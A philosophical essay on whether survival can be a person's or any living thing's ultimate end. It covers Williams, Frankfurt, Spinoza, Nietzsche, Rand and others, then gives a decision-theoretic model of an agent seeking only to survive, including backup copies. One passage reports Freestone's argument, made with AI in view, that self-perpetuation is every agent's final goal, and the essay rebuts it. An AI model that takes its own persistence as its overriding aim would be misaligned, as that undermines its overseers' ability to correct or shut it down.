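Mitchell-Yellin proposes that what people value gives them reason to go on. On the account he sketches, to value something is to be disposed to think it good, to respond to it emotionally and see reason to do so, and to be motivated to protect or promote it. He uses this account to discuss immortality and does not say whether someone could value just her own survival, but nothing in it seems to rule that out. She could think it good that she is alive, feel relieved when a scan is clear, think the relief appropriate,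 and take her pills. He does mention that on Williams's theory the desire to remain alive could not be a person's only categorical desire, because Williams thinks a character requires several. That is an objection to her only if she values nothing else, and only for someone who accepts that theory of character.

Rosati's view also does not rely on projects. According to Mitchell-Yellin, Rosati holds that we value human existence as a source of reasons that do not depend on desire. The cellist could then have a reason to live even after losing interest in the cello.

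### Explaining the desire and justifying it

Natural selection may explain why people love living. It may also explain why they are jealous and eat too much sugar, so the explanation alone does not justify anything. Frankfurt does not claim that it does. He says our interest in survival gives us a great many reasons but is not itself grounded in reasons. He also thinks nothing is important in itself and all our reasons go back to what we cannot help caring about, so for him the love of living is one of the places where justification starts.

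Frankfurt still thinks people can be irrational about what they love. David Hume wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Frankfurt agrees that such a man makes no logical mistake, but says we would call him crazy because he is willing to do something we could not bring ourselves to do. Similarly, he says that a person who loves death for its own sake has not overlooked anything or made an error, but that we could make no sense of his life, and he calls that person's will "deformed". By this standard, people who love living are not irrational. But the standard depends on what human beings can and cannot bring themselves to care about, so a different kind of creature that could not help being indifferent to its own death would presumably be just as reasonable by its own standard.

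The obvious worry is that being unable to help a desire does little to justify it, since a man may be unable to help wanting to gamble. In *Some Mysteries of Love*, Frankfurt says that we can measure one love only against the other things we love. If a love is wholehearted and does not conflict with the others, a person has no basis within himself for rejecting it, and accepting it is not arbitrary. A gambler who loves his family does have a basis for objecting to his gambling, because it is ruining them.

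This gives the desire to live a justification of a sort, in the sense that it can survive a person's own reflection as long as it fits with the rest of what she loves. For most people it fits most of the time. It would not fit for one of Seneca's parents who handed over a child in order to live longer, if that parent loved the child. Oddly, the desire would easily survive reflection in someone who loved nothing except living, because it would have nothing to conflict with.

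Moran asks why reasons should end in love in particular. Philosophers of many kinds accept that reasons end somewhere, and some would say they end in habit or passion. His question applies to Frankfurt's whole theory, but it is especially awkward for the love of living. People who go on living as a matter of course may do so out of habit rather than love, and an observer could not tell the difference.

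Frankfurt also holds that to love something is to be concerned, for its own sake, with its existence and its good, and to accept no substitute for it. A father who wanted his son to go on existing, but did not mind whether the boy was well or ill, would not love him in this sense. If a woman loves living in this sense, she must care about how well she lives as well as how long, which is more than wanting merely to exist. The "prerational urge" to survive that Frankfurt mentions is closer to wanting merely to exist, but it is less obviously love.

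### Why someone who loves living needs other ends

Frankfurt (2009) begins *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* with the contrast between means and ends. In *Some Mysteries of Love*, he argues that final ends are also useful, so the usual assumption that value passes only from ends to means is mistaken.

Suppose a woman is restoring an old wooden boat. According to the usual view, her sanding is worth doing because it will give her a seaworthy boat. Frankfurt thinks, contrary to that view, that the sanding also adds to the value of having the boat as her goal. Wanting the boat gives her something worthwhile to do all morning, and people need that for its own sake. So her goal is useful to her even before she reaches it, but only because she really wants the boat. If she thought of it purely as a way of filling her mornings, she would not much care whether the planks fitted, and the work would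 soon seem pointless.

None of this shows that someone who loves living needs any end besides staying alive. If she only needs a final end to make her activity worthwhile, survival can be that end. It gives her a reason to cook, exercise and lock the door at night. In a famine, staying alive may take the whole day. For a healthy person with a pension, though, it might take only two hours, leaving another fourteen waking hours to fill.

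Frankfurt's account of boredom explains why those fourteen hours would be a problem for her in particular. He says that when we are bored, we do not care what is going on, our attention weakens, and we stop noticing differences between things. If this went far enough, there would be no conscious experience left. He therefore treats our dislike of boredom as a form of the instinct for self-preservation, one that protects the active self rather than the body. A woman who loved living, in the sense of being awake and active, would have a reason to find things that interested her. If she wanted only to keep her heart beating, she would have that reason only if boredom made her careless about her health. Frankfurt probably exaggerates the danger, since bored people fall asleep and wake up again, and prisoners have survived years of monotony with their minds intact.

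Acquiring final ends for this reason is also hard. Love is not under our direct control, so she can't decide to love boats. She can only spend time around them and see what happens. If she comes to love them, she will care about them for their own sake, and she may one day take a risk for them that she would not have taken before. A woman who began by wanting only to live might get to know her granddaughter to stay interested in life, and end up running into a burning house after her. Frankfurt says that loving is always risky for creatures who can be hurt, and that we should be careful what we love. Someone who wanted to live above all else would have to be more careful than most people, but if boredom threatens the self as he says, loving nothing would also be unsafe.

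### A man with no projects left

A retired carpenter of sixty-eight has lost his wife, and his hands are too stiff for woodwork. His friends have moved away or died. He is not in pain, and he no longer cries about any of this, but he isn't trying to do anything or looking after anyone. His doctor finds a growth that will kill him quietly within the year unless a surgeon removes it. He asks for the operation. When the surgeon asks what he is looking forward to, he answers that there is nothing in particular and he would just like to be around.

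Williams would probably suspect that the carpenter wants more than he says. He may hope that something will turn up, be curious about who will win the next election, or wish, without having put it into words, that he will come to care about something again. Any of these would be enough to support his desire to live. If he has none of them, Williams can still be glad that the man has an instinct to keep himself alive, but would doubt that this instinct could settle whether to go on if the man seriously asked himself that question.

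Frankfurt would say that the carpenter has a reason to have the operation because he loves living, and that the surgeon's question was beside the point. But Frankfurt also discusses people who have lost everything they cared about. Quinn's *The Reasons of Love*, a review of Frankfurt's 2004 book of the same name, describes a rudimentary kind of self-love that someone can have even if he loves nothing else, which is the desire to have goals he cares about for their own sake. This is very close to Williams's wish that new desires will come along. If the carpenter has this desire, Frankfurt and Williams can agree that he has a reason to live, though Frankfurt would say that he would have one even without it.

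Bagnoli's criticism of Williams is relevant to the carpenter because his projects have stopped. She reads Williams as holding that a person's reasons must be rooted in what moves him now. She concludes that categorical desires are "not really categorical in any interesting sense", because they give life meaning only for as long as a person happens to have them. So when the carpenter gave up woodwork he lost the reason it gave him, and an interest he will take up next spring gives him no reason now, unless he already hopes for something of the kind. Bagnoli contrasts this with Kant's view that reasoning can produce new motives without starting from desires a person already has. If Kant is right, a conclusion about what he ought to do could move the carpenter to go on living, even though none of his projects required it. Williams denies that reasoning can do this, but Bagnoli argues that his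 objection assumes what it is meant to prove.

To find out whether the carpenter wants only to live, we would have to take away his hope of becoming interested in something else. Suppose the surgeon tells him that after the operation he will be awake and comfortable for another twenty years, and will go on wanting to be alive, but will never become interested in anything else. If he now refuses the operation, he had been hoping for something more all along, and Williams was right about him. But he may think it over for a week and still agree to it. Williams could call this a drive and deny that it is a reason, but the carpenter has decided calmly, knowing all the facts. It is hard to see what he lacks that the cellist has when she says she just wants to play.

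Frankfurt could not easily welcome the carpenter's answer. He says that a person who stayed conscious without any final ends would be "dreadfully bored". The carpenter would still have one final end, but it would give him very little to do while he was safe and well. If boredom wears away the active self, he might have less and less of the living that Frankfurt thinks people love. The carpenter might reply that he had spent most of the past year sitting in his kitchen doing nothing and had not minded.

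## Arguments from the nature of living things

Williams and Frankfurt argued about what a person's desire to live can do for her. Other writers have tried to show that the nature of living things makes survival the ultimate end of each of them. If they are right, the carpenter has a reason to have his operation that doesn't depend on what he loves or hopes for.

### Spinoza on striving to persist

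The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) laid out his main work like a geometry book, with numbered propositions and proofs. Part III of Spinoza's *Ethics* contains an argument that everything strives to go on existing:

- **Proposition 4:** Only an external cause can destroy a thing. Spinoza thinks this is self-evident, because the definition of a thing states what the thing is and includes nothing that would take it away.
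- **Proposition 5:** If one thing can destroy another, the two cannot exist together in the same subject. Otherwise the subject would contain something able to destroy it.
- **Proposition 6:** Everything, so far as it is in itself, strives to persist in its being. Particular things express God's power in a definite way, they contain nothing that could destroy them, and they are opposed to whatever could.
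- **Proposition 7:** This striving is simply the actual essence of the thing.

Spinoza's Latin word for striving is *conatus*, and he means it to cover everything, stones included.

Proposition 4 is less obvious than Spinoza thinks. A lit candle and a time bomb seem to destroy themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) points out. Spinoza could deny that a bomb is really a single thing, or say that whoever set the timer is the external cause. He also attributes suicide to external causes. His example in Part IV is Seneca, whom a tyrant forced to open his own veins. This explanation fits Seneca better than it fits a healthy man under no threat who calmly decides he has lived long enough. Spinoza would say that hidden external causes had affected the man's mind, but if he can always say this, no case could count against Proposition 4.

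Even if Proposition 4 is true, Proposition 6 doesn't follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a thing that doesn't strive for its own destruction needn't strive to persist, because it might strive for something else or for nothing at all. Suppose a woman spends her days painting and never thinks about her health. The fact that nothing in her aims at her death doesn't show that anything in her aims at her survival. Spinoza can explain why she must strive for something, since on his view she is a particular form of God's power, but he hasn't explained why that something can't just be painting.

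One way to close the gap is to weaken the conclusion. Striving to persist can be read as meaning only that a thing stays as it is unless something else changes it, as a moving body keeps going in a straight line until something stops or turns it. *Conatus* was a technical term in Descartes's physics, and Spinoza's wording in Proposition 6 echoes a principle of inertia. The proof comes closer to working on this reading, but the proposition no longer describes people very well. A student who is learning Greek is not trying to stay as she is, and Spinoza thinks that people strive to know more and to live with greater force. The proof doesn't show that everything strives for more in this way.

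Proposition 8 adds that the striving involves no definite length of time. If a thing's own power ran out after a set time, the thing would be destroying itself, contrary to Proposition 4. The striving therefore has no built-in end, although this is weaker than a desire to live for ever.

### What Spinoza means by persisting

In Part IV of the *Ethics*, Spinoza seems to accept the existence-first view outright. He says in Proposition 25 that nobody strives to preserve his being for the sake of anything else, and he calls the striving to preserve oneself the first and only foundation of virtue. According to Proposition 20, the more someone strives to preserve his being, and is able to, the more virtue he has. Spinoza acknowledges that some people think only of money or esteem, but he calls such greed and ambition kinds of madness. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he thinks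 that fully rational people would always seek to persist.

Spinoza's idea of persisting is very different from staying alive as long as possible. In Propositions 23 and 24 he says that we act from virtue only when we act from understanding, and that acting, living and preserving our being under the guidance of reason are all the same thing. He adds in Proposition 26 that through reason we strive only to understand, and in Proposition 28 that the mind's highest good is knowledge of God, whom he identifies with nature. In Proposition 67 he says that a free man thinks of death less than of anything else, so a man preoccupied with avoiding death would not be free in this sense, however long he lived.

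Spinoza can make this change because he thinks a mind is active only when it understands. When its ideas are confused, other things are partly responsible for what it does. So a mind that understands more has more power of its own, and he thinks the mind strives to preserve this power. This view has some plausibility, since a family may feel that they have lost someone whose mind has gone, even though her body is healthy.

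But understanding more and lasting longer can conflict. Suppose a virologist can spend five years studying a disease that will probably infect and kill her, or take a safe job in which she will learn nothing new. Propositions 26 to 28 seem to favour studying the disease, while someone who wanted above all to go on existing would take the safe job. Spinoza considers a similar conflict in his note to Proposition 72, where he asks whether a man may lie to save himself from immediate death. He says no, because reason would then have to recommend that everyone lie, and people could make no honest agreements with one another. Someone whose ultimate goal was only to go on existing would lie if it was likely to work.

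### Nietzsche's objection

Friedrich Nietzsche warns in section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) against treating self-preservation as the basic drive of living things. He says that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the most frequent results. He calls the drive to self-preservation a superfluous appeal to purposes and blames it on Spinoza's inconsistency, presumably because Spinoza had denied elsewhere in the *Ethics* that nature acts for the sake of ends.

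An action can regularly have a result that isn't its goal. Someone who walks every day wears out her shoes, but that isn't why she walks. Similarly, a squirrel eats because it is hungry and runs because it is frightened, and as a result it stays alive. It may never want to stay alive as such, and we can explain all of its behavior without supposing that it does.

Nietzsche's own view, that living things want above all to discharge their strength, is harder to accept than his objection to Spinoza. A bear that sleeps through the winter seems to be saving its strength. Wanting to discharge strength is also a purpose, so Nietzsche needs evidence for it, just as Spinoza needs evidence that living things aim to survive. But the objection doesn't depend on Nietzsche's view. Even if an animal's behaviour regularly helps it survive, we still have to find out whether the animal aims at survival. We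 have more evidence about people, because they can know what survival is and say that they want it.

### Rand's argument

Ayn Rand begins with values. She asks why there are any, and answers that there are values because there are living things. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep, so there are values only where someone acts for a goal.
2. Only living things act for goals of their own, because only they can cease to exist and must act to prevent it.
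3. Lesser goals require an ultimate end, since otherwise each means would lead only to another means.
4. Life is the only thing that is an end in itself.
5. So an organism's own life is its ultimate value. Whatever furthers its life is good for it, and whatever threatens its life is bad.

A cat chases a mouse and the mouse runs away. Unlike a stone, each has something to gain or lose, and each would eventually die if it stopped acting in these ways. Rand's reason for the fourth step, in a passage reproduced in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Ultimate Value*, is that life is "a value gained and kept by a constant process of action". She means that living consists of the activity that keeps one alive, so life, unlike money or medicine, doesn't have to be for anything else.

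Nozick also asked why the ultimate end has to be life. The third step shows at most that there must be some ultimate end, and happiness or the glory of God would end the series of means just as well. Other critics reply that the first two steps show only that life is a universal means, needed for other ends as a violin is needed for violin music.

A defender of Rand could answer that life is not a separate means in the way that a violin is. Moen explains that for Rand, valuing both sustains life and makes up a large part of it. When a woman plays the cello because she loves music, her playing is part of her life. But it doesn't follow that she plays for the sake of living, just as she doesn't speak for the sake of grammar even though she follows its rules whenever she speaks.

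Nathaniel Branden, Rand's close associate at the time, argued that anyone who acts without taking life as the standard contradicts himself, since acting presupposes that one values being alive. Moen is willing to grant that everyone who acts values life to some extent. But a man who lives for pleasure can value his life a great deal, because he can't enjoy anything without it, and still value pleasure more. He would contradict himself only if he claimed his life was worth nothing to him.

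Rand says that morality rests on a choice to live. If a person chooses to live, he can use ethics to work out what that choice requires, and if he doesn't, nature will take its course. This seems to leave death as the only alternative to making life one's ultimate end. Allan Gotthelf, one of Rand's interpreters, says that a basic choice not to live is "simply a shutting down". But most people who reject Rand's ethics go on living. Moen gives followers of Kant and utilitarians as apparent examples. They protect their lives, for instance by looking both ways before they cross the road, for the sake of ends that they rank above survival.

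### Two kinds of robot

Rand argues that values depend on the possibility of death. She imagines an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can change, damage or destroy, and she says it could have no values because it would have nothing to lose. But besides being unable to die, the robot is also such that nothing that happens makes any difference to it, and that alone may be why it lacks values.

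Moen uses two imaginary robots to argue that a thing can face destruction without having values, and vice versa. The first robot can be destroyed and can act to prevent this, but it has no feelings. Moen thinks it has no reason to protect itself, because it wouldn't care what happened. The second robot can't be destroyed but has the full range of human emotions. It would be very sad if its house burned down, so Moen thinks it has a reason not to set fire to the house.

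One could object that feelings exist to keep creatures alive, so an indestructible robot couldn't have them. Moen answers that the robot could still have feelings, even though they would be useless to it. He also gives an example that doesn't depend on the robot, in which you are about to have an operation that will go equally well whether or not you pay five dollars for an anaesthetic. Without it you will be in terrible pain but suffer no lasting psychological harm. You clearly have a reason to pay that has nothing to do with staying alive.

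The anaesthetic example shows that existence is not your only final end, but existence could still be your highest end, since paying for the anaesthetic doesn't shorten your life. Moen has a better example for testing this. The authorities will execute you tomorrow, and you can choose between a lethal injection, which will kill you in ten minutes, and crucifixion, which will take two days. He thinks you should clearly choose the injection. Someone who gave existence absolute priority would have to choose the cross, as Maecenas does in his poem. If you would choose the injection, you accept that something else can outweigh two days of life.

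Moen thinks the purpose of living is happiness, so he holds that it is rational to choose to live if and only if one has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. His examples show that pain matters, and perhaps that a creature needs feelings to have reasons at all, but they don't establish his conclusion. The robot with emotions might care about its house, or about finishing a proof, for reasons beyond the pleasure it expected.

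Moen also argues that happiness is a better place than life for justification to stop. On Rand's view we have to choose life as our ultimate value, whereas we can't help recognising that happiness is better than suffering. Frankfurt would say that people can't help loving life either, which makes the difference smaller than Moen suggests. Still, people who are tired of life usually go on disliking pain, so the contrast may have some merit.

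### Survival or flourishing

Rand's readers disagree about what she means by "life". She often writes as if she means survival, since her argument starts from the fact that living things can die. But she also says she means the survival of man "qua man", that is, of a rational being over his whole lifespan, and not merely physical survival. Some readers take this to mean flourishing, a life that includes happiness, ambition and achievement. In a 1936 letter she says a quick death is preferable to a "living death".

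Whether Rand means that a person's ultimate end is to survive or to live as a human being should makes a large practical difference. Suppose an embezzler looks after his health and will never get caught. If his ultimate end is survival, Rand can criticise him only by showing that embezzling is likely to shorten his life. If his ultimate end is to live as a human being should, she can say that stealing is no way for a rational person to live, but then she has to explain where this standard comes from.

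According to Moen, Rand uses "qua man" in two senses. In the first, a man has to live as a man because he would soon die if he tried to live as a snail. This is obviously true, but it rules out very little, and the embezzler satisfies it. In the second, some of the lives a man could successfully live are better than others. Rand needs this second claim, but the facts about survival don't support it.

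Rand says that maintaining one's life and pursuing happiness are "two aspects of the same achievement", so she might deny that the two readings ever conflict. Often they don't, because someone with no pleasure in her life may lose the will to look after herself, and so even a person who wanted only to survive would have a reason to be happy. But Moen points out that this makes happiness only a means to survival, so a miserable life would be perfectly all right for anyone who could endure it and stay alive.

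He also describes a case where the two clearly conflict. A man has a disease that will kill him in two years but won't hurt until the last few days. He can buy a drug that will give him two or three more months, but it costs three-quarters of his salary and will make him feel sick all the time. If survival is his ultimate end, he should buy it. Moen thinks the man should spend the two years in comfort instead, which would mean that length of life is not what matters most.

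### Ho on an organism alone in space

A more recent draft paper, *Survival is the Ultimate End* (Ho, 2017), avoids some of these problems by changing what "survival" means. Ho argues that survival is the only ultimate end of every living thing, mainly against followers of Aristotle who think that a living thing's end is to flourish as a member of its species. He imagines a rabbit that grows wings and can now find food more quickly. The wings are good for the rabbit although rabbits aren't supposed to have any, so he concludes that its species doesn't determine what is good for it.

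Ho then imagines an otherwise empty universe with one living thing, which has no feelings. It belongs to no species, because nothing else is like it, and it has no one to help. He thinks it still has an ultimate end because it is alive, and that survival is the only plausible candidate. Next he adds asteroids, which the creature builds into pyramids, and a second organism. He thinks neither addition gives the creature a new end, even if it is well suited to building pyramids or helping its neighbour. For the same reason, he denies that reproduction is an end for living things, however regularly they reproduce.

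The creature may not have an end at all, though. Ho assumes from the start that living things have ends they ought to realise, and someone who doubts this will see only a chemical process that keeps itself going. Moen would say that the creature, much like his robot without feelings, has no reason to preserve itself, and Ho gives him little reason to change his mind.

The step from the empty universe to ours has a further problem, which is that some ends may apply only in certain circumstances. A woman alone on an island has no one to keep promises to, but if a ship arrives and she makes the captain a promise, she has a reason to keep it. Ho finds it implausible that a living thing's ultimate end should depend on what else exists. But even if he is right about the lone creature, he has shown only that survival is an end for living things everywhere, not that they can have no others.

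Ho uses "survival" to mean self-sustenance, the process by which living matter keeps itself going, rather than staying alive for as long as possible, being healthy, or barely getting by. He says the end is the process itself, not how long it lasts. So the principle "Survive" doesn't settle whether a creature should live for one second or a million years, or whether Mrs. Muff would be better off with wings or with a second heart. He says we have to answer such questions by finding out what is realistically possible and then using intuitive judgement.

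Ho's view is therefore very different from wanting mere existence. The man with the fatal disease couldn't decide what to do from the goal of survival alone. He would have to decide which sort of life was best, and Ho lets him consider pleasure, knowledge, friendship and art as possible parts of a human way of surviving. In practice he would be asking the same questions as someone who wanted to live for those things. Ho could say that they matter because people who lack them lose the motivation to live and tend to die sooner. But that doesn't explain why a dying woman would ask to hear music on her last afternoon, when she doesn't expect it to prolong her life.

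Ho does put survival first in one respect. He says that if the world changed so that people could stay alive only by killing and eating each other, it would be a plausible rule that in general they should do so.

### Why selection can favour an early death

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when the creatures that have it leave more descendants. Staying alive usually helps, because a dead animal can't breed, so selection has filled the world with creatures that are good at it. But when long life and breeding conflict, selection favours whichever way of living leaves more descendants, so the fact that creatures are good at staying alive doesn't show that Spinoza and Rand were right.

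Sockeye salmon hatch in fresh water, grow up at sea, and swim back up the rivers to breed. They stop eating when they enter the river, and they use up their bodies swimming upstream, producing eggs or sperm, and fighting for places to spawn. They breed once and die, usually within a few weeks.

A simple calculation shows how selection can produce this. Suppose a more cautious fish held something back. It would lay n eggs in a season and have a chance p of surviving to breed again the next time. Over its life it would lay, on average,

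n + pn + p²n + … = n / (1 − p)

eggs. If n is 2,000 and p is 0.2, this comes to 2,500. A fish that held nothing back and laid 3,000 eggs before it died would do better, provided that each egg was equally likely to grow into a breeding adult and the population stayed about the same size. The trait of dying after breeding would then spread. If the journey were safer and p were 0.5, the cautious fish would lay 4,000 eggs on average, and caution would win. Some Atlantic salmon do survive to breed again.

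Sockeye die partly because they mature sexually, not only because their journey is hard. When biologists castrated young kokanee, which are sockeye that spend their lives in lakes, some lived to about twice the usual age. This is awkward for Spinoza's Proposition 4, because the salmon, rather like the lit candle, seems to destroy itself. Spinoza could blame the river, or say that the changes that kill the fish don't belong to its essence, but those changes are as much a part of its normal development as growing fins.

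If our ultimate end were whatever selection built us for, it would be reproduction, or more exactly the spread of one's genes, rather than survival. A childless woman who lived happily to a hundred would then have failed, which few people accept. And explaining a trait, such as jealousy, doesn't justify it. Ho avoids the problem by denying that patterns in nature show what a creature's ends are, but then he can't appeal to the fact that living things generally keep themselves alive.

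### What persists and what aims to persist

In *There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone argues that only self-perpetuation deserves to be called a goal. He is writing about AI, but he intends the argument to apply to everything. Anything that fails to keep itself going disappears, so whatever else a thing does will last only if it helps the thing keep going. He concludes that self-perpetuation is the final goal and that all other apparent goals serve it.

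One of Freestone's examples is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria release a signalling substance and glow only when enough of it builds up around them, which happens when they are crowded together inside the squid. Their light hides the squid from predators below by matching the night sky, and the squid feeds them sugar. Freestone says the bacteria glow because glowing has helped bacteria like them to survive and multiply, and that it would be backward to think they keep themselves going in order to glow.

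This explains well why the bacteria glow, but it doesn't show that they have a goal. On a beach where the waves have ground down the soft rock, most of the remaining pebbles are hard. Their hardness explains why they are still there, but they are not trying to last. We find the things that persisted because the others are gone, whether or not any of them aimed to persist. Freestone admits that his principle is tautological and that even survival is not a goal in the strict sense. But if nothing has goals in the strict sense, self-perpetuation can't be the only real goal.

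Freestone also says that an organism that doesn't put self-perpetuation above everything else will die before it can achieve any other goal. The salmon is a counterexample, at least if the goal is the survival of the individual fish, because it needs to survive only until it has spawned. Freestone says in a footnote that the body perpetuates itself during an organism's lifetime, and the genes do so in the long run. That lets him count the salmon as a success, but only because he now means the survival of its genes, which is not what someone who wants to go on living wants.

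A commenter on the post pointed out that many people want sex without children. Freestone replied that if enough people behaved like that, humans would start to disappear. That may be true, but it doesn't change what a couple using contraception want. Selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, and the couple can have that desire without caring whether they have children.

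## What an agent that sought only to survive would choose

A pure survivor is an agent whose only ultimate goal is to continue existing. Even if no living thing fits this description, we can ask how such an agent would behave. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it knows how likely each option is to kill it and that no other agent's survival conflicts with its own. Most of the figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

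### "Survive" names several goals

Someone offers the agent either fifty more years for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of a thousand years and a 90% chance of immediate death. Which option it should choose depends on what it means by surviving.

| What the agent wants | Fifty certain years | The gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest risk of dying now | 0% | 90% | Fifty years |
| The most expected years | 50 | 100 | The gamble |
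| The best chance of being alive in 40 years | 100% | 10% | Fifty years |
| The best chance of being alive in 60 years | 0% | 10% | The gamble |
| The best chance of never dying | 0% | 0% | Indifferent |

We find the expected years by multiplying each possible length of life by its probability and adding the results. The gamble gives 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 years. This is an average over many such gambles, and the agent would die at once in nine out of ten of them.

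Each row describes an agent that wants only to survive, but these agents would choose differently. An agent can't settle the choice by wanting all of these things, because here they conflict. It needs a view about how much a distant year is worth compared with a near one, which doesn't follow from wanting to exist.

### Gambling for more years

Maximising expected years, which may look like the natural reading of the goal, leads to extreme gambles. Suppose the agent starts with fifty certain years, and each offer doubles the length of its life while cutting its chance of getting that life by a tenth. Every offer multiplies its expected years by 1.8, so the agent accepts them all, and after 44 offers it has less than a 1% chance of surviving the day.

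Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a blog post based on an argument by Wei Dai, gives a more extreme version. You start with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. Each trade reduces your remaining chance of survival by a millionth, and makes your new lifespan ten to the power of the old one. After more than two billion trades, you have one chance in 10^1000 of an unimaginably long life. Yudkowsky says the dilemma confuses him because every trade looks worth making, yet the result looks terrible.

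An agent can avoid this if extra years matter less and less to it, so that the value of a life never exceeds some ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 and each further century closes half of the remaining gap, fifty years are worth about 0.29 and a thousand years about 0.999. The agent turns down the original gamble, which is worth only about 0.1, and no promised lifespan could make it swap fifty certain years for a chance of survival below 29%. It is still a pure survivor, since it always prefers a longer life to a shorter one. But it is so cautious about long lives that it would refuse to take a one-in-a-thousand risk of immediate death in order to live a million years instead of a thousand.

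### What a pastime costs

Suppose the agent doesn't age and has a constant 0.001 chance of dying each year. Its expected life is 1 divided by that risk, or about 1,000 years. If it takes up rock climbing, which adds 0.0001 to the yearly risk, its expected life falls to 1/0.0011, or about 909 years. A pure survivor that maximises expected years would refuse to climb, even if climbing shortened its expected life by only an hour. It might go for walks if the benefit to its heart outweighed the risk from traffic.

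An agent with valued ends can weigh the 91 years against the climbing. Let a year without climbing be worth 1, and a year with it 1 + g. Climbing is worth the risk if

(1 + g) / 0.0011 > 1 / 0.001,

which means that g must be more than 0.1. So the agent should climb if doing so makes each year more than a tenth better.

The required gain is the added risk divided by the risk the agent already runs. If its life were otherwise ten times safer, climbing would cut its expected life from 10,000 years to 5,000, and to be worthwhile it would have to double the value of each year. A person who will die in fifty years anyway loses about six weeks of expected life from the same added risk. An agent with a very long future has reason to be careful even when it wants to live for the sake of other things, so its caution is poor evidence that it wants only to survive.

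For a more realistic figure, Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* uses the 2019 death rate of Americans aged thirty, 0.13% a year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level forever would live about 770 years on average. She would have a 27% chance of reaching 1,000 and about two chances in a million of reaching 10,000.

An agent that sought only to survive would be indifferent between Lee's empty life and a full life of equal length and risk. If the empty life were one second longer, the agent would choose it.

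Some people who aren't pure survivors would also trade quality of life for length. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a long enough life that is barely good at every moment is better for a person than a short excellent one. Adding 10,000 years at a wellbeing level of 0.1 to a life of eighty years at 10 doesn't seem to make that life worse. Spreading the good things evenly and raising the average slightly, so that every year is at 0.2, seems to improve it. So 10,080 years at 0.2 are better than the original eighty at 10. Many people find that hard to accept, but anyone who judges a life by adding up the good in each year has to accept it. A pure survivor would accept the extra years even if they contained nothing good.

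### Survival first, with other ends below it

A less single-minded agent might love music for its own sake and still give survival absolute priority. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes how such rankings work for moral requirements. Options are ordered like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent compares its options by survival and considers music only when they tie on survival.

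Two options hardly ever give the agent exactly the same chance of survival. If it crosses the room to put on a record, it may fall, and if it stays in its chair, it very slightly raises its risk of a blood clot. One of these risks is almost certainly smaller, and the agent has to take the less risky option, so its love of music has almost no effect on what it does.

Smith explains why treating death as infinitely bad fails to express this priority. Suppose a doctor can choose between three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease, but have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient. An infinite loss multiplied by any of these chances is still infinite, so all three medicines would be equally bad and the doctor would have no reason to pick the safest. The dictionary ordering avoids this problem because it compares the chances themselves.

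That ordering satisfies all the usual axioms of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity requires that if a year with music is better than a year without it, and a year without it is better than death, then some gamble between a year with music and death is exactly as good as the year without music. No such gamble exists for our agent, because any added chance of death makes the gamble worse than the year without music. Smith thinks it is not obvious that we must accept continuity, since many people believe that nobody should risk a disaster for a minor benefit. But most of us would drive to a pharmacy to get a friend headache medicine, knowing that somebody could die in an accident on the way.

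Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of applying absolute priority to risky choices has serious problems. If an agent avoids any risk to the higher good, the lower goods no longer affect its choices, as has happened with music. If it gives the higher good priority only when the loss is certain, the priority will almost never matter, because almost nothing is certain. It could instead set a threshold, such as one in a million, and let music count whenever the risk is lower than that. But suppose each of two concerts carries a risk of 0.8 in a million. Considered separately, each concert is permitted whether or not the agent goes to the other, but going to both is not, because the combined risk is about 1.6 in a million.

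Ignoring small risks is also dangerous for an agent that wants to live a long time. If an agent with an expected life of 1,000 years takes fifty extra risks a day, each with just under a one-in-a-million chance of killing it, its yearly chance of dying rises by about 1.8 percentage points and its expected life falls to about 52 years.

Huemer considers applying the threshold to a whole series of actions. He objects that any court system that tries millions of people will exceed the limit for punishing the innocent, and that the proof one jury needs would depend on what other juries had done. These objections have less force for an agent that cares only about its own life. It could limit its total risk and choose the concerts it liked best within that limit. But it would then be accepting a lower chance of survival in order to hear music, so survival would no longer have absolute priority.

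Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) is more optimistic, holding that priority theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. According to Smith, Lee-Stronach would ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, which can vary with the stakes. Smith also adopts a threshold, but warns that it can make the theory unstable. Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. On his view, a chance p of losing something with weight W counts for p × W, so an agent could value its life enormously and still occasionally go to a concert.

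### When an agent could live for ever

If the yearly risk of death never falls below some fixed amount, the agent will certainly die in the end. Its chance of lasting t years at a constant risk μ is (1 − μ)^t, which shrinks towards zero. If the risk changes from year to year, its chance of never dying is

(1 − μ₁) × (1 − μ₂) × (1 − μ₃) × …

As long as death is not certain in any single year, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃ + … is finite. The risk must therefore fall fast enough to keep the sum finite. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) works out the case where the risk falls as a power of time. If the risk in year t is 0.01/t², the sum is about 0.016 and the agent has roughly a 98% chance of living forever. If the risk is 0.01/t, the sum grows without limit and the agent is certain to die eventually, although it has about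 an 87% chance of reaching a million years.

Sandberg and Armstrong think that a finite being can't eliminate every risk, and suggest keeping backup copies. If each copy has an independent chance μ of being destroyed in a given period, the chance of losing all N is μ^N. To have a chance of surviving forever, the agent then needs the number of copies to grow only with the logarithm of time. If each copy has a one in ten chance of being destroyed each year, for example, the agent can replace any lost copies and add a new one each time its total age grows ninefold. But the risks may not be independent, because one accident might destroy all the copies, and matter itself may eventually become too unstable to store them.

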